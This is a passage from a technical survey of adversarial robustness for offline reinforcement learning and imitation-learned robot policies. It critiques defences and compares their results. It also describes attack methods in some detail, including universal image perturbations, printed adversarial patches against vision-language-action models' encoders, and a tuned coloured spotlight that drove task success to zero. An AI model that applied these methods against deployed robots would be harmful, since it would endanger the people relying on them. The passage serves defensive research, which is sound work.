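The number ᾱ sets the noise level, and *z_θ* is the network's noise prediction, which also depends on the previous action and the previous four state estimates. For a true position of 0.30, ᾱ = 0.99 and a noise draw of 1, the network receives about 0.40. If it predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is 0.31. In use, the method removes the noise in ten steps, runs this process 50 times in parallel and averages the results.

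This is also supervised learning from stored data. The log contains the true states, so the trainer can make as many pairs of noisy and clean observations as they want. Errors can build up because each estimate becomes an input to the next, and training on perfect histories would hide this. Yang and Xu therefore feed the network its own earlier estimates for a few steps during training and add up the errors. On Hopper, the version trained without this drifted away from the true path, but training over six or more steps at a time fixed the problem.

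The table shows scores under an action-difference attack. Yang and Xu did not rescale the sensor readings, so their budgets are not comparable with those in the RORL experiments.

| Robot and data | Budget | RORL, no attack | RORL, attacked | RORL with DMBP, attacked | TD3+BC, attacked | TD3+BC with DMBP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 108.5 | 14.1 | 54.3 | 4.7 | 65.4 |
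| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 66.7 | 22.5 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 110.4 | 36.6 | 59.0 | 27.2 | 60.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 103.1 | 51.6 | 97.5 | 6.1 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 104.8 | 61.9 | 83.8 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 90.5 | 8.8 | 70.8 |

The predictor improves scores much more than smoothing does, especially with medium-replay data, where RORL with the predictor stays close to its clean score. With expert data, the predictor helps less and sometimes lowers the score. Under a critic attack on Hopper, RORL trained on expert data scored 79.8 alone and 59.4 with the predictor. Expert data contains few stumbles, so the predictor probably has little basis for estimating the state of a robot that has begun to fall.

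RORL's sensitivity also varies widely between robots. With medium-replay data and plain Gaussian noise, its HalfCheetah score fell from 66.7 to 43.5 at a noise level of 0.10 and to 30.3 at 0.15. Its Walker2d score stayed at about 89 throughout. The comparison probably understates what RORL can do, because Yang and Xu trained it with the suggested settings for each dataset, and for expert and medium-replay data the RORL paper lists only its clean-benchmark settings, with training budgets of at most 0.01.

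A bigger doubt is that the attacks were weak. The attacker draws 20 random perturbations, passes each one through the predictor and keeps the most harmful one. This accounts for the predictor, but it is even weaker than the 50-point search in the RORL experiments, where gradient steps did far more damage than that search. An attacker who followed gradients through the ten denoising steps, or who shifted the estimate slowly over many time steps, might do much better. The derivation also assumes that the agent sees its first state correctly. There is strong evidence that DMBP protects against sensor noise, and it can fill in readings from failed sensors, but its protection against a capable adversary is still mostly untested.

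A trainer with only a fixed dataset can still train a policy adversarially by perturbing the stored states in the loss. RORL does this, and the effect is measurable, since removing its policy smoothing lowered its Walker2d score by 12 points under the action-difference attack. Yang and Xu describe and test RORL themselves, yet they motivate their own approach with the claim that "agents cannot be adversarially trained in the offline setting". That is true only of online adversarial training, because nobody can attack the drivers who recorded the log or find out where the attacked car would have gone. Their claim is reasonable to the extent that a fixed dataset limits how much perturbing stored states can achieve.

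### Does learning by imitation resist corrupted data?

So far we have assumed that the recorded data are correct. Real logs contain sensor faults and mistakes, and someone may have tampered with them. Corrupted data are a different threat from an attack on the deployed agent, but they affect which offline algorithms are a sound base for a robust policy.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, added random noise of one standard deviation to the observations, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of each dataset's transitions. EDAC, which does very well on clean data, lost much of its score. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% on average, but it scores lower on clean data because it ignores rewards. IQL scored well and resisted corruption of observations, actions and rewards, but not of next states.

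IQL learns its policy by weighted imitation. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,A(s,a)\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With β = 1, an action that is better than average by 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action that is worse by 1 counts 0.37 times as much. A bad value estimate can only change how much weight a recorded action gets. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest critic values, so a corrupted critic can lead it to actions that are absent from the data. When Yang and colleagues tested IQL's components separately, its weighted policy learning contributed more to its robustness than its special value-function loss.

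They also prove a bound on the damage. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, corruption lowers the policy's value by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of transitions, ζ the total amount of corruption and *M* a coverage ratio. The bound goes to zero if the corruption grows more slowly than the dataset, which they call a mild assumption. A fixed share of bad data, such as the 30% in their own experiments, does not satisfy it, because ζ then grows in proportion to *N*. The constant is also the same enormous one as in the consistency bound. At γ = 0.99, the result says something only if *M*ζ/*N* is below 0.0001. The experiments are better evidence for IQL's resistance than the theorem.

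Corrupted next states do more harm because they produce a few extreme targets for the critic, and a squared loss gives those targets great influence. Robust IQL replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the threshold at 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50. Robust IQL also rescales the observations and replaces the minimum over the critics with a less extreme quantile, since the minimum made training unstable. Yang and colleagues report that the resulting algorithm withstands all four kinds of corruption.

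None of this shows that IQL resists an adversary who changes what the deployed agent observes. However, when noise corrupts a recorded observation, the recorded action stays the same, so the policy learns to take that action when its observation is slightly wrong. This is the perturbed loss from supervised adversarial training, with random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Random perturbations did far less damage than chosen ones in most of the experiments above, so training on them is probably a weak defence. Adding worst-case smoothing to IQL also brought modest gains on Walker2d and Hopper, which suggests that imitation alone had left the policy somewhat vulnerable.

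## Can a policy that imitates demonstrations be made robust?

Unlike IQL, behaviour cloning has no rewards or critic, so the trainer can't use defences that weight errors by their Q-values. The trainer can still perturb the recorded observations and use the demonstrated actions as labels.

### How small errors grow

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that learns air hockey from a few human demonstrations. When the puck arrives at an angle the human never faced, the arm moves slightly wrong and reaches a position missing from the demonstrations. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and it may eventually miss the puck completely. Researchers call this mismatch between the training states and the states the robot later encounters covariate shift.

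A rough calculation shows how quickly such errors build up. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in 1% of the demonstrated states, and after its first mistake every action is wrong until the episode ends. Over 100 steps, it would make about 37 mistakes on average. If it recovered after every mistake, the average would be 1.

An attacker can cause the policy's first mistake instead of waiting for it. If one false reading does this at the first step, all 100 actions are wrong. The attacker can also keep supplying false readings, like those that held the car 30 centimetres from the centre line, where no driver in the log had ever been.

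There are two kinds of remedy, and they can conflict because a single reading isn't enough to determine whether the car is where it appears to be. Suppose the reading is *x* = 0.30. If the car is really there, it should steer back by 0.15. If it is actually at 0.20 and the reading is false, it should steer back by 0.10. Widening the range of recorded states teaches the policy what to do in the first case, and training on perturbed readings teaches it to stay steady in the second.

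### Widening the recorded states

DART adds noise to the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator is driving a car, for example, the noise pushes the car off the centre line and the driver steers back, so the log contains both the unusual state and the right response to it. *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method.

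DART chooses noise that resembles the learner's own errors. After each round of demonstrations it trains a policy, compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, and uses the spread of the differences as the noise for the next round:

$$\Sigma_{k+1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\big)^{\top}$$

If the cloned policy's steering typically differs from the driver's by 0.05, the next round's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. But this formula measures the differences on clean observations. An adversary with ε = 0.1 can change the policy's steering by 0.15, three times as much, and in the same direction every time. A natural change would be to compute the differences on perturbed observations, though the larger noise would give the driver a rougher ride.

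DART also assumes that the demonstrators are good. Tahara and colleagues tested DART on a simulated excavator that had to strip soil to a depth of about one metre, using a mixture of good and overly shallow demonstrations. The DART policy dug reliably but too shallow. Weighting the demonstrations by how well they achieved the task, without adding noise, produced a policy that drifted and dug in the wrong place. Combining the weights with DART's noise worked best.

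Noise injection requires new demonstrations, which gives up the main attraction of training on stored data. When nobody can collect more, the trainer can reweight what is already there. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, propose a method called DrilDICE, which trains the policy against the least favourable weighting *d* of the recorded states:

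$$\min_\pi\;\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),a(s))\big]-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,D)$$

The second term keeps *d* close to the data distribution *D*. A further condition requires *d* to be a distribution that some policy could produce, so a state can be only as common as the starting states and the transitions into it allow. If both the second term and this condition were removed, the worst case would put all the weight on the state with the largest error.

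DrilDICE helps a lot when the data are lopsided. In Walker2d, when the expert dataset was resampled so that half of it came from states near a reference point, plain cloning scored 22.9 and DrilDICE scored 73.7. DrilDICE did best of six methods in 17 of 18 such settings. But it helps much less when important states are nearly absent. In HalfCheetah, with most of the data drawn from late in each episode, plain cloning scored 2.4 and DrilDICE scored 5.7.

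Seo and colleagues do not test their method against attacks, and it would probably do little against one. Every recorded transition follows an expert action, so the extra condition, if it held exactly, would allow only the distribution of states that the expert visits, but an attacked robot takes other actions and reaches other states.

Mehta and colleagues leave the data alone and change the policy so that it returns to the demonstrated states. Let *e* be the gap between the robot's state and a nearby recorded one. If the robot moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is its action, then for small gaps

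$$\dot e = A\,e,\qquad A=\nabla_x f+\nabla_u f\,\nabla_x\pi$$

The gap shrinks if every eigenvalue of *A* has a negative real part. Suppose that steering the car by *g* = 0.5*x* + *v* lowers its sideways speed by *g* each second. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and both eigenvalues have real part −0.5, so a displacement shrinks to about 61% of its size each second, apart from some swinging. A bad copy that steers by 0.5*x* − 0.1*v* has eigenvalues with real part +0.05, and the car swings wider and wider. Stable-BC adds the positive real parts to the usual cloning loss as a penalty.

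This needs a model of how things move, and robots usually come with a model of their own motion but not of the puck's. In that case Stable-BC penalises instability in the robot's own part of *A* and the sensitivity of the robot's motion to the puck. The second penalty is close to a consistency regulariser and has the same drawback, because it discourages the arm from responding to the puck, which it must do to block it. Mehta and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the robot can drift, but the bound grows exponentially with time. If the norm of the robot's part of *A* is 1, the bound grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten seconds. The experiments support the method better than this bound does. Mehta and colleagues report that it beat existing methods in simulation and in air hockey with human teachers.

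Stability also helps under attack. Because its policy is stable, the car with false readings settles 30 centimetres off the centre line instead of leaving the road. Halving both steering coefficients, as a consistency penalty might, halves the change in steering at each step, but the car still settles at 30 centimetres. Steering by *x* + *v* instead raises the possible change at each step from 0.15 to 0.20, but the car settles at 20 centimetres, so this policy is more robust over the whole drive despite being more sensitive at each step.

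### One fixed perturbation for a whole task

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five imitation methods with universal perturbations. Such an attack adds the same pattern δ to every camera image. The attacker computes it once, from the demonstrations, by raising the loss that the policy's training lowered:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),a)\big]$$

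The three simulated robot-arm tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The perturbation budget was 0.0625, or 16 brightness levels out of 256, far more than the single level in most of the Atari experiments. The attack did not change the robot's readings of its own joints. The table gives success rates over 150 trials, without and with the perturbation.

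| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM, a network with memory | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit cloning, which scores candidate actions | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy, which refines a random action in steps | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT, a transformer that predicts coded actions | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

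Plain cloning and the network with memory failed most completely. Implicit cloning looks robust, but the only evidence comes from Lift, because the method could barely do the other two tasks even without perturbations. Memory did not help. A policy with memory could notice a sudden jump in its readings, but a fixed pattern causes none after the first frame.

How well an attack transfers depends on the task. On Lift, a pattern computed for one plain cloning policy left a separately trained one with 77% success and barely affected diffusion policies, so much of the damage there depended on knowing the exact weights. On Square, a pattern computed for a diffusion policy cut plain cloning to 4% success, compared with 64% under random noise of the same size. It also cut VQ-BeT from 68% to 22%. A pattern computed for plain cloning had little effect on the diffusion policy there, which still succeeded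 93% of the time.

Some of the apparent transfer of attacks is just sensitivity to noise. Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks cut success on Lift by up to 88%. The largest drop was for LSTM-GMM, from 95% to 11%, but random noise alone lowered its success rate to 41%.

Kalra and colleagues do not test any defences and leave adversarial training to future work. Their attack needs only the network, the demonstrations and the training loss. Whoever trains the policy has all three, so they can compute the same perturbations and train against them without a simulator or a reward.

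### Steadying the visual encoder

The most extensive tests of this idea use vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on large models that already handle images and text. Developers fine-tune them on demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into arm movements. OpenVLA and π₀ are two widely used examples. LIBERO, the usual simulated benchmark, has four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

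*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense against adversarial patches. An attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, but the patch covers only a small area, here 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 5%. Someone could print one and leave it on the table. The paper's attack, EDPA, targets the visual encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings. It searches for the patch that most changes the embeddings and most disrupts their match with the words of the instruction.

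The defence fine-tunes the encoder and nothing else:

1. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and starts with a patch of random noise.
2. At each iteration, the trainer draws a batch of images and instructions from the robot dataset.
3. One gradient step makes the patch more harmful to the current encoder.
4. The trainer pastes the patch onto the images and runs the encoder on both the clean and the patched versions.
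5. The encoder's weights move so that both outputs come closer to what the frozen copy gives for the clean image.
6. After every 1,000 iterations the patch goes back to random noise, so that the encoder does not merely learn to ignore one particular patch.

With *E* for the encoder being trained, *E*₀ for the frozen copy and *v* ⊕ δ for the patched image, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|^2+\tfrac12\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|^2$$

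This is distillation with a clean teacher and a perturbed student, as in Robust Student-DQN, except that the teacher supplies embeddings instead of actions. Training therefore doesn't require the demonstrated actions, but the loss treats all changes in the embeddings alike, whether or not they would alter what the arm does.

For OpenVLA, the success rates were as follows:

| Task set | No patch, original | No patch, fine-tuned | EDPA patch, original | EDPA patch, fine-tuned |
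|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

The defence lowered average success without a patch only from 74.7% to 73.3%. Under a patch of random noise, it raised average success from 53.3% to 72.9%, almost eliminating the effect of the noise. Against EDPA, it recovers less than half of the clean success rate, and almost nothing on the long tasks, where one mistake among many steps is enough to fail. It also helped against two older patch attacks that target the arm's movements instead of the embeddings, raising average success from about 3% to 22% and 39%.

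### Moving a defence from one task to another

Developers often fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each set of tasks, and each copy would need its own adversarial training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found a way to avoid that. They subtract the encoder's weights before adversarial fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and add the difference to the encoder of a policy for other tasks:

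$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{target}}+\Delta_i$$

The target policy needs no adversarial training, but its encoder must have the same architecture and the same starting weights.

Averaging the differences from two tasks was worse than using the better one alone. The two differences were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so averaging them shortened the result. For example, two arrows of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the average to the mean length of the originals, which meant multiplying it by 1.35. Multiplying it by 2 lowered success both with and without an attack.

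They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that also uses a wrist camera, with patches in both views. The differences came from Spatial and Object, and the targets were Goal and Long. In the last column, the attacker computed new patches against each defended model.

| Defence | Goal / Long, no patch | Goal / Long, original patches | Goal / Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% / 93.2% | 22.2% / 10.0% | 22.2% / 10.0% |
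| Difference from Spatial alone | 93.0% / 90.2% | 87.2% / 68.6% | 72.6% / 34.6% |
| Stretched average | 97.2% / 92.4% | 95.4% / 79.4% | 81.2% / 46.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on the target tasks | 96.4% / 92.6% | 96.2% / 85.2% | 85.4% / 43.8% |

The transferred defence works almost as well as one trained on the target tasks, possibly because every task involves the same arm. Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches tend to look like robot arms and suggested that the encoder is overfitted to the arm's appearance. If so, reducing this overfitting on one task would help on all of them.

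The last column is the fairest test, and even the best defence on the long tasks fails more than half the time in it. The choice of patches may also explain why the two studies disagree. Xu and colleagues report 26.1% success on Goal for their fine-tuned OpenVLA under EDPA, while Zhang and colleagues report 60.4% for the same model, defence and attack. Zhang and colleagues used patches made for the undefended model. Xu and colleagues do not specify which patches they used, but if they made them for the defended model, their lower success rate would be expected.

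Patches that disrupt the model's attention, meaning which parts of the image it draws on, do more damage. When Zhang and colleagues tested them, OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' encoder fine-tuning had 2.8% success on Goal and 1.0% on Long, and the transferred version of the defence did no better. SARF, a fine-tuning method designed against attention attacks, kept success at 73.0% and 43.2%, and its weight differences transferred almost as well as the older method's had against EDPA. The protection that transfers to a new task is mainly against the attacks used in the original training.

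Zhang and colleagues also ran physical trials, with π₀ controlling a tabletop arm in four tasks and 100 trials per task and condition. Printed patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. The transferred defence raised it to 45.8%, and adversarial fine-tuning on the task itself raised it to 48.5%. With 400 trials behind each average, both gains are far beyond chance, but the 2.7-point gap between the two defences could be due to chance. A difference taken from a single task helped much less than in simulation, raising success to only 27.5%. The paper gives no physical success rates for the defended policies without a patch, so whether the defences reduce success on a real robot in ordinary use is unknown.

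### Training on a list of disturbances

A trainer can also expose the model to a fixed list of disturbances instead of searching for the worst case. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) compiled 28 kinds, 12 in the instruction and 16 in the image, including gibberish added to the text, sensor noise, blocked views and shifted images. They argue that the model needs to attend to fine detail in clean images but ignore it in disturbed ones, so training on both at once creates conflicting gradients.

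The method trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from demonstrations with disturbances, first in the text and then in the images, that grow stronger and more frequent. In the second, it trains only on clean demonstrations. Both stages use the same loss.

| OpenVLA version | Text, trained kinds | Text, new kinds | Image, trained kinds | Image, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
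| Original | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

The gains are large for text and small for images, and success without any disturbance barely changed, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Separating the stages beats mixing the data by about three points for text and by 0.1 and 1.2 points for images, which is weak evidence that clean and disturbed data conflict in training. The measured gradients don't show much conflict either. In the original model, the cosine similarity between clean and disturbed gradients was 0.09 for text and 0.51 for images, whereas conflicting gradients would have a negative value. The second stage did improve success, even under disturbances, presumably because the first stage had weakened the model's basic skill at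 the tasks.

Training on a list of disturbances also protects the policy only up to the strengths on the list. OpenVLA trained this way succeeded in 65.0% of trials under the Gaussian image noise in the paper's own benchmark, but in only 1.0% under the stronger noise in its comparison with other methods. RobustVLA, which trains with heavier noise, succeeded in 60.9% under that stronger noise. None of these disturbances adapts to the model, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate attacker.

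### Robust to lighting, blind to colour

Training with random disturbances can seem to protect a policy completely and still do serious harm. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with a coloured spotlight. They tuned its height, colour, brightness and beam width to cause the most failures, and the success rate on the Spatial tasks fell from 81.2% to zero. They then trained a second model on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It succeeded in 79.4% of trials in normal light and 78.8% under the spotlight.

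The second model had stopped using colour, so its robustness came with a greater loss of ability than its benchmark results suggest. On greyscale images it still succeeded in 80.1% of trials, while the original model failed every time. The benchmark did not reveal the loss because its tasks rarely require distinguishing objects of the same shape by colour.

A real robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The table gives success rates over 80 trials.

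| SmolVLA version | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes to all colour properties | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue left alone | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In normal light, the second model picked the wrong ball in 46% of trials and succeeded in 49%, so its choice was close to random. This was unavoidable because the random changes in training could turn any hue into any other, so the same image of a ball could be labelled "pick it up" or "leave it". This is the same conflict as with the post in the middle of the lane.

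The remedy, ChromaGuard, removes hue from the random changes and keeps the rest. Watanabe and colleagues formulate it as training against the worst allowed change, but in practice they draw changes at random because searching for the worst one would take too much computation. ChromaGuard also did best on a harder task with red and pink objects, with 82.5% success in normal light and 72.5% under attack. With π₀.₅, a larger model, it raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0%. Success in normal light rose only from 47.5% to 51.3%, and there the undefended model was already close to guessing between the balls.

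ChromaGuard works because its designers knew that the instruction's meaning depended on hue. If the robot had to pick the lighter of two grey balls, random changes in brightness would presumably cause the same trouble, and the trainer would have to keep brightness unchanged instead.

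## Can the long-run cost of an attack be estimated without carrying it out?

The imitation defences use no rewards, so they can only keep a robot's actions steady. When the stored data include rewards, the trainer can also estimate how much reward an attacked agent would lose over the rest of an episode, and teach the policy to avoid situations where that loss would be large. Alternating training measures the loss by repeatedly letting a learned adversary attack the agent, but the trainer can also compute it from stored transitions.

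### The worst action an adversary could cause

An adversary who changes only observations can do harm only through the agent's own actions. Liang and colleagues built their method, WocaR-RL, on this fact. Let *A*_adv(*s*) be the set of actions that the policy would take for some reading in the box *B*(*s*). If the adversary attacks at every later step and always causes the most harmful action in this set, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* satisfies

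$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

The underlined *Q* is the worst-case value. Its target uses the lowest value among the next actions the adversary can make the agent take, rather than the highest value among all next actions, as in DQN.

Suppose a stored transition has a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the worst-case values in the next state are 10 for left, 8 for straight on and 2 for right. The car's policy ranks left highest.

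- If no allowed perturbation changes that choice, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- If a perturbation can make the car go straight on, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.
- If a perturbation can also make it turn right, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

A second critic learns these targets from ordinary batches by minimizing the usual squared error. Old transitions remain usable when the policy changes because the reward and next state depend only on the true state and the action. Only *A*_adv depends on the current policy, and the trainer can recompute it from the network's weights.

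The exact set of actions the adversary can cause is hard to compute, so WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to bound each output of the policy above and below. The resulting range contains all of these actions, and usually some that the adversary can't cause. For example, if the car's policy sets both the steering and the brake from the same reading, the range includes the hardest left turn without braking, even if every reading that produces that turn also produces braking. Adding actions to the set can only lower the minimum, so this error makes the estimate pessimistic.

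Liang and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The bound holds if the minimum is exact and the critic is accurate. With continuous actions, they search the range with 50 steps of gradient descent, which could miss the worst action and make the estimate too high.

### Using the estimate to choose actions

The policy's loss combines the ordinary loss with two others:

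$$L(\pi)=L_{\text{RL}}-\kappa_1\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\underline{Q}(s,a)\Big]+\kappa_2\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[w(s)\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

The κ₁ term rewards actions with a high worst-case value, whereas a consistency penalty can't compare actions on that basis. Suppose one route is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one, and another is worth 8 and 7. If the policy simply maximised the ordinary value plus κ₁ times the worst-case value, it would switch to the second route once κ₁ exceeded 0.4.

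The κ₂ term is a consistency penalty with a weight for each state,

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The best and worst steering might differ in value by 0.1 in the middle of an empty lane and by 8 next to a ditch, so the same inconsistency counts 80 times as much near the ditch. Liang and colleagues computed the weight for a DQN agent in Pong and found that it was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle. Adding the weight to the penalty of Zhang and colleagues also made those agents more robust.

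The method does best against attackers that plan ahead. The table gives scores for a perturbation budget of three brightness levels. PA-AD is an adversary that uses reinforcement learning to decide which way to push the agent's actions, then searches for a perturbation that has that effect.

| Agent | Pong, PGD | Pong, PA-AD | Bank Heist, no attack | Bank Heist, PGD | Bank Heist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
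| Plain DQN | −21.0 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| Consistency penalty | 21.0 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.0 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

In Bank Heist, WocaR-RL, RADIAL and the consistency penalty all keep at least 94% of their clean score under PGD, which looks only one step ahead. Under PA-AD, WocaR-RL keeps 62%, RADIAL 43% and the consistency penalty 39%. The paper lists the same PGD score and standard deviation for RADIAL and the consistency penalty, so one of those entries may be a copying error. WocaR-RL took about 18 hours to train, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for the consistency penalty.

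Training with WocaR-RL also taught the Walker2d robot to lower its body, which presumably makes it harder to topple, whatever the adversary does next.

Liang and colleagues checked the estimate by tracking it during training on Walker2d and Ant and comparing it with the reward agents earned under the PA-AD attack. The two followed the same trend. Their scales differ because the training code normalises rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimated loss is the right size. It supports using the estimate to tell which of two policies is more robust, but not to predict either policy's score.

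### One critic for both players

Nakanishi and colleagues wanted a similar estimate for SAC, the off-policy actor-critic method that rewards randomness. They called their method Virtual Alternative Training (VALT) because it imitates alternating training without running the adversary's half.

An adversary can learn in the same way as an agent. It sees the true state, its action is the false observation *ŝ*, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinarily it would need its own critic to estimate how much each false observation pays in the long run. But for a fixed policy, that value is already available from the agent's critic:

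$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

If a false reading makes the car turn right, and turning right is worth 2 to the agent in the true state, then the reading is worth −2 to the adversary. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so separate critics for the agent and the adversary would learn the same values with opposite signs.

This works only if the agent's critic accounts for the attack. An ordinary critic estimates an action's value assuming no later interference, so an attacker who uses it sees only the effect of a single false observation. VALT's critic learns from targets in which the adversary also perturbs the next observation. The usual recursion then carries the harm from later attacks back to the estimated values of earlier decisions, such as the choice between the narrow bridge and the wide one.

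Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The agent acts, and the transition goes into the replay buffer with the true states.
2. For a stored next state *s*′, the adversary chooses a false observation, the policy chooses an action from it, and the critic's value for that action in the true *s*′ goes into the target.
3. For a stored state *s*, the adversary again chooses a false observation, and the actor changes its response to increase the critic's value in the true *s*.
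4. In one of the two variants, the network that represents the adversary also takes a training step, using the agent's critic.

On three of the four robots in their experiments, Nakanishi and colleagues also added a consistency penalty.

### Softening the worst case

A hard worst case puts all the probability on one perturbation, which may change abruptly when the policy changes a little. VALT instead lets the adversary choose a distribution ν over false observations and charges it for moving away from a reference distribution *p*, such as equal probability throughout the box:

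$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\big[V(s,\hat s)\big]+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

Here *V*(*s*, *ŝ*) is what the agent can expect in the true state *s* if it acts on *ŝ*, including SAC's bonus for randomness. The solution is

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)=\frac{p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big)}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are three possible false readings, equally likely under *p*, and acting on them is worth 10, 8 and 2.

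| α | Weight on 10 | Weight on 8 | Weight on 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.7 |

A small α gives nearly the worst-case attack, and a very large α gives random noise. Nakanishi and colleagues used values between 2 and 8 in tasks where discounted returns were typically 300 to 500. At α = 4, the adversary is 2.7 times as likely to choose a perturbation that lowers the return by 4 more than another, so it reacts to differences of about 1% of the return.

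The VALT-SOFT variant uses these weights. With continuous readings, the trainer can't list every perturbation, so a second network, the adversary, learns to produce false observations with approximately these probabilities. It learns from stored states and the agent's critic, and needs no episodes of its own. Resetting and retraining the adversary every 1,000 or 2,000 steps made the results slightly more stable, perhaps because an old adversary can get stuck on a perturbation that is no longer the worst.

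The other variant, VALT-EPS, has no adversary network. With probability κ it uses the worst perturbation that two PGD steps can find, and otherwise it draws one at random from the box. With κ = 0.5, the three readings above give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.7, or about 4.3. The trainer raises κ from 0 to 1 over the first 80% to 90% of training, so by the end it always uses the PGD perturbation.

Two PGD steps may miss the worst perturbation, which makes the estimated loss too small. The approximation in WocaR-RL's bounds has the opposite effect.

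### What the contraction theorems guarantee

Nakanishi and colleagues prove that both variants' value updates are contractions, and Liang and colleagues prove the same for WocaR-RL. This means each round of updates multiplies the largest disagreement between two critics' estimates by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 100 shrinks to at most 37 after 100 rounds. Every starting point leads to the same final values, so a policy's worst-case value is well defined and can be found by repeating the updates.

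The theorems hold for a fixed policy and for exact updates of every state and action. They do not cover a neural network that learns from samples while the policy changes, and they do not show that training ends with a robust policy.

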